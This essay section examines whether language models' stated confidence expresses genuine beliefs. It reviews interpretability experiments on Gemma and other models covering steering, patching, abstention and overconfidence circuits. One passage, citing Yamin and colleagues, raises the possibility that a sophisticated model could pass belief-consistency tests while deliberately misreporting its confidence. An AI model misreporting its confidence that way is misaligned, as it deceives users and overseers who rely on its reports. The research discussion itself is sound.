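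A model might handle confidence in its own answer differently from other probabilities about the world, even though in principle it is one of them. "Is Uruguay the right answer?" and "Did Uruguay win?" have the same answer once the question is clear. But when a model rates its own answer, it has already picked that answer over the alternatives, and if its estimates contain random errors, it will tend to pick answers that it overrates. It may also take the fact that it gave an answer as evidence for the answer, and its training may have taught it to stand by what it has written. None of this applies when a model reads a stranger's medical profile and no answer has yet been given.

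A direct test would use Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts but make the unknown fact whether the model's own answer to an exam question is correct. Until someone runs this test on the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence about what "15%" means in a forecast, but weaker evidence about what "80%" means when a model says it after answering "Uruguay".

### What interpretationists and their critics should conclude

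Like Goldstein and Lederman, interpretationists hold that whether a system has beliefs depends on how well attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour. They can therefore take Smolin and Wilder's results as strong evidence that the best models have degrees of belief about kidney disease, Werewolf players and survey experiments. But they should accept that these beliefs depend partly on the reasoning in a particular conversation and are imprecise, since an unrelated remark about coffee can shift them. Attributing beliefs and desires to models also predicts their behaviour badly when they ignore a penalty of 100 points, so an interpretationist shouldn't assume that a model has a definite degree of belief in its own answers just because it has one about a patient.

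Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that critics can accept all these predictions and still deny that models have beliefs. Sixteen thermometers in one room will agree closely, and a single number will predict all their readings, although none of them affects the others. Similarly, a profile of an elderly patient with diabetes might shift each of the 16 replies towards "likely" even if no common belief produces them. The hidden number $z$ would then measure how strongly the profile suggests disease to the model.

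An interpretationist could answer that having a belief amounts to responding to the evidence in the same appropriate way across many decisions. That isn't enough for a critic who takes a credence to be an internal state that causes both the report and the choice. Consistent behaviour can't settle this disagreement. Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests would mean only that nobody had shown the reported belief to be false, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting on purpose. The critic needs evidence from inside the model, such as an experiment that changes one internal state and finds that the stated number and the choice both change with it.

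## Inside Gemma: how the number is produced

Researchers can try the critic's experiment on open models because they can read and change the activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token and updates layer by layer. Most of the relevant experiments use Google's Gemma models.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked when a model forms the confidence it later writes down. The model might work out a rating only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result, and retrieve it when asked.

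The main prompt helps to separate these hypotheses. It contains a trivia question and the answer Gemma 3 27B gave earlier, followed by a line break. It then requests a confidence rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and ends with "Confidence:". Gemma must give the rating immediately, without written reasoning. A token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break can depend on the answer but not on the request. If they already contain a confidence signal that affects the rating, Gemma must have computed that signal without being prompted to rate its confidence.

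### Five ways to interfere

The researchers altered Gemma's processing in five ways to see how the rating changed. The simplest was steering, which adds a direction to the activations, as Nikas and colleagues did for ambiguity. The confidence direction was the difference in average activations between 25 answers that Gemma had rated very high and 25 it had rated very low. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction doesn't just reflect whether an answer was right.

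Adding this direction at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. Steering also worked at the final colon, just before Gemma writes the rating, but it worked best there at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break.

Patching tests whether the activations at one token are enough to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which dropped Gemma's ratings to the bottom of the scale. They then restored the original activations at the line break without restoring the answer. At layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none. In the reverse test, called noising, they left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average, which partly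 disrupted the ratings.

These results could still mean that the line break holds only the content of the answer, which Gemma evaluates later. To check, the researchers swapped the line break's activations between different questions. When a highly rated answer received the activations from a low-rated one, its rating fell, and the opposite swap raised the low-rated answer's rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect. So the swap carried over a level of confidence, even though the questions and answers were unrelated.

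The last method blocks attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For this method, the researchers used a shorter prompt in which they asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked route | Ratings that changed | Layers where blocking mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | about 10%, the same as for an irrelevant route | none |
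| From the line break to the final colon | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22 to 28 |

Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon, but there must be other routes too. With the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon made no difference, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens of instructions in between. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break could attend to it.

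These experiments are good evidence that Gemma evaluates an answer before anyone asks it to. But the prompt begins by telling Gemma that it will see an answer it gave earlier, which may hint that a judgment is coming. The experiments also show only that Gemma evaluates answers when it reads them, because it was reading a finished answer that it had originally written after a different prompt, which included the rating instructions.

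The pattern was similar when the researchers asked for a percentage, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. On a multiple-choice exam, Gemma's swap results were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping worked at the line break but noising had no effect. The written reasoning already contained information about the model's confidence, especially near the end, so the model could probably get it from there.

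### How much token probabilities explain

The stored signal appears to contain more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues computed six summaries of these probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the value for the first token. Together they explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no effect on the rating.

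Gemma had also rated each answer when it first wrote it, and those earlier ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the later ones. Much of the variation therefore depends on the prompt, so no measure from the original conversation could be expected to account for all of it. Even so, token probability explained only 10%, well below 40%, which counts against reading the stated number as a report of token probability.

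Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so the evaluation is richer only in the sense that it contains information beyond token probability. The activations predict the rating because they help produce it, which doesn't show what Gemma was evaluating.

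The result is less informative about sample frequency, which counts all wordings of an answer together. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with repeated samples, so the stored signal could still be related to how often Gemma would give the same answer.

### Standing by an answer

In a later solo study, Kumaran proposed that the signal is mostly about something other than correctness. Models in that study rated their answers and later chose whether to commit to them or abstain. They had not been told about this choice when they gave the ratings.

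Kumaran compared the ratings with a calibrated token probability, which is the probability the model gave its chosen option, after a temperature adjustment to match accuracy on other questions. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the answer was correct and whether the model later committed to it. The version of SimpleQA used here has four options per question.

| Test | Model | Rating: correctness | Rating: commitment | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: commitment |
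|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
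| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The gap appears in the ratings but not reliably in token probability. Kumaran concludes from this that stated confidence is better understood as a sign of the model's readiness to commit than as an estimate of correctness.

However, the ratings weren't much better than token probability at predicting commitment. Averaged over the eight rows, the AUROCs for commitment were 0.74 for the ratings and 0.73 for token probability. For correctness, they were 0.59 and 0.71. The ratings have a larger gap mainly because they are worse at detecting mistakes. For some models, written percentages predicted commitment better than the ten-step scale did, with AUROCs on SimpleQA of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Qwen 3.

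### Could it be a threshold?

A gap like this can appear even when the rating is a well-calibrated estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 60% and gets 30 of them right, and rates another 50 at 80% and gets 40 right. It commits whenever its rating is above 70%. The ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but their AUROC for correctness is 0.62.

Kumaran tries to rule this problem out. He uses token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness and subtracts from each rating the part that token probability predicts. If the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, he argues, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. But the remainder of the ten-step rating predicted abstention for every model and test, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

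The argument doesn't seem to work. In the alternative Kumaran describes, the model compares its noisy rating with a threshold, so the noise also affects the decision. Suppose a model overrates "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because the name is familiar. The error raises the rating and makes the model more likely to commit to Sydney, which is still wrong. The remainder would then predict commitment and not correctness, as Kumaran found. His test does show that whatever pushes the rating up or down also affects the later decision, so the errors aren't only random slips in writing the number. It can't show whether the model is misjudging correctness or has a separate readiness to commit.

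For some models, the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5. Kumaran takes this as stronger evidence against a truth signal, but the subtraction alone can cause it. If a model gives nearly every answer the top rating, subtracting the part that token probability predicts leaves a score that falls as token probability rises. In one case, where more than 98% of a model's percentages were 100, the remainder's AUROC was 0.215. Kumaran treats that case as degenerate, but a milder form of the problem may affect other cases.

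The gap between commitment and correctness also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think. Kumaran tested them on four sets of questions, and the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. The comparison with token probability is weaker here because a reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before writing it. The answer's token probability can therefore be very high even if the reasoning expressed doubt. Kumaran had token probabilities for seven of the combinations, and the ratings detected mistakes better than token probability did in four of them.

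### Predicting and changing the decision

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations immediately after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. A probe predicting whether Gemma would later abstain had an AUROC of 0.94, and a probe predicting whether the answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before Gemma had answered, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53.

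The activations predicted the decision much better than they predicted correctness. This is not very surprising, because the decision is Gemma's own, while correctness depends on facts that Gemma may not have learned. Recordings of a student's brain would probably predict whether she hands in an answer better than whether the answer is right, even if she cares only about being right. Comparing the activations with the ratings is more informative. Even combined with token probability, the ratings predicted the decision with an AUROC of only about 0.82, so the rating expresses only part of what leads to the decision.

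The two probes' directions were almost at right angles to each other. Miao and Ungar had a similar result in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. According to *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), they found that the direction for stated confidence was nearly at right angles to one that predicted accuracy, and they used steering to bring stated confidence closer to the accuracy signal.

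This is useful for correcting a model's numbers, but the two signals can still be related. On a chart of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles, yet taller people tend to weigh more. The angle also depends on the model and on what researchers compare. Kumaran found that the directions for stated confidence and token probability were very similar in Gemma 3 (a cosine of about 0.80, where 1 means identical) but much less so in Gemma 4 (0.35 to 0.48).

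To test whether Gemma 4's direction for stated confidence affects its decision to answer or abstain, Kumaran removed the part shared with the direction for token probability and added the rest just before the decision. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained only 15% of the time without steering. The direction for token probability also changed Gemma 4's decisions after Kumaran removed the shared part from it.

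An earlier experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had a much larger effect on Gemma 3. The model's abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. But the direction used came from how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, not from stated confidence, so it's unsurprising that adding it changed how often the model abstained.

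These experiments come close to what the critic wanted. Changing Gemma 3's activations after the answer changed its rating, and adding a direction taken from the same position in Gemma 4 changed its decision. But the two results come from different models, and in Gemma 4 Kumaran added the direction at a later point. A more direct test would be to make one change just after the answer and measure its effect on both the rating and the decision.

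### Where the studies seem to disagree

*Causal Evidence* also found a confidence signal before the answer. Gemma 3's activations at the last token before it answered explained 39% of the variance in its later ratings. Kumaran and colleagues could explain only about 20% from the same position, and changing the activations there had no effect. One likely reason for the difference is that *Causal Evidence* used multiple-choice questions, so Gemma could evaluate the options before choosing one. With an open question, Gemma has nothing to evaluate until it has produced an answer. The 39% figure shows that the activations contained information about the later rating, but it doesn't show that Gemma used that information to produce the rating.

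A bigger conflict concerns how good the evaluation is. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, each with about 3 billion parameters. They took wrong answers that had high ratings, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases where the swap made the model favour lower ratings. Such cases fit the supplied-answer tests, which showed that models often favour answers they would have written themselves. The researchers then traced which parts of the network accounted for the difference.

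A small set of parts, mostly in the middle and late layers, produced much of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74 to 79% of that preference. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on two other sets. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these parts respond to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it's correct.

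That may still be compatible with a richer evaluation of the answer, because the two studies explain different things. Kumaran and colleagues studied why some answers get higher ratings than others, while Zhao and colleagues selected overconfident mistakes and studied why their ratings were too high. A model could have both a signal somewhat related to correctness and a general tendency towards high numbers. Zhao and colleagues also altered components only at the last token of the prompt, so the components they found might turn an earlier evaluation into a number. Model size could also matter, since Gemma 3 has about nine times as many parameters as their main models.

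Steering these parts greatly improved calibration, lowering the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 on one set of factual questions. Weaker steering left a higher ECE of 0.063 but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 against 0.161. The stronger steering therefore made the confidence numbers better calibrated but less informative about individual answers. This can happen when steering lowers average confidence to the right level but removes useful differences between answers.

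### Is the number about readiness to commit?

Kumaran's proposal adds another possible meaning for stated confidence, in which "80%" after an answer means something like "I'm fairly ready to stand by this". This could explain some of the odder results about supplied answers. A model may be readier to stand by an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. And if a model is ready to defend whichever of four competing options it appears to have chosen, its ratings of the four could add up to far more than 100%.

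Still, we would also expect the number to be linked to commitment if it were about correctness, because a person who is 90% sure of an answer is usually more willing to give it than one who is 50% sure. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. A signal that predicts commitment well and correctness badly could therefore be a bad estimate of correctness that the model relies on anyway.

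Knowing what causes a report doesn't settle what the report is about. The forecaster says "70%" because of activity in her brain, but she is talking about rain. Likewise, the signal at the line break helps cause Gemma's rating, but the rating need not be about that signal. It matters more what the signal responds to and how the model uses it, which the experiments only partly show. For example, Kumaran and colleagues didn't test whether telling the model to sound confident or uncertain changes the stored signal or only the step that turns it into a rating. Readings from truth probes changed little when a model was prompted to play Darwin, so a persona might affect only the later step, but those probes weren't measuring confidence.

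Readiness to commit depends on the consequences of a mistake, which is a more specific problem for the proposal. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt included a warning to be careful, but on only 35% when Kumaran left the warning out. It had rated its answers beforehand, so the same ratings went with two different levels of commitment. If an "80%" measured readiness to commit, it would be unclear which prompt it applied to, whereas an estimate of correctness could be the same under both.

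A claim that stated confidence is about commitment also has to specify the kind of commitment, because a model can persist in an error when it has to answer and still abstain when it can. Tran asked Qwen 2.5 7B trivia questions and then asked it to answer again. Its stated confidence fell over the conversation, though its accuracy stayed flat. When the second answer was still wrong, asking again almost never corrected it. But when Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of those questions, and on 62% of the ones it had answered correctly both times.

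The proposal is also hard to extend beyond a model's own answers. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the probability a model stated for a patient's disease predicted its decisions about that patient, even though the model had no earlier answer to stand by. The number might reflect readiness to commit when a model rates its own answer, and refer to the event when it makes a forecast. But then "80%" would refer to different things in the two cases, even though the requests are worded in much the same way.

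One way to test the proposal would be to vary the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty rises from 1 point to 100, the rating should stay the same if it is about correctness and fall if it is about readiness to commit. The penalty would have to be stated before the question, so that it could affect the signal at the line break as well as the final number. The test would also need a model whose decisions change with the penalty, since several models kept answering however large it was.
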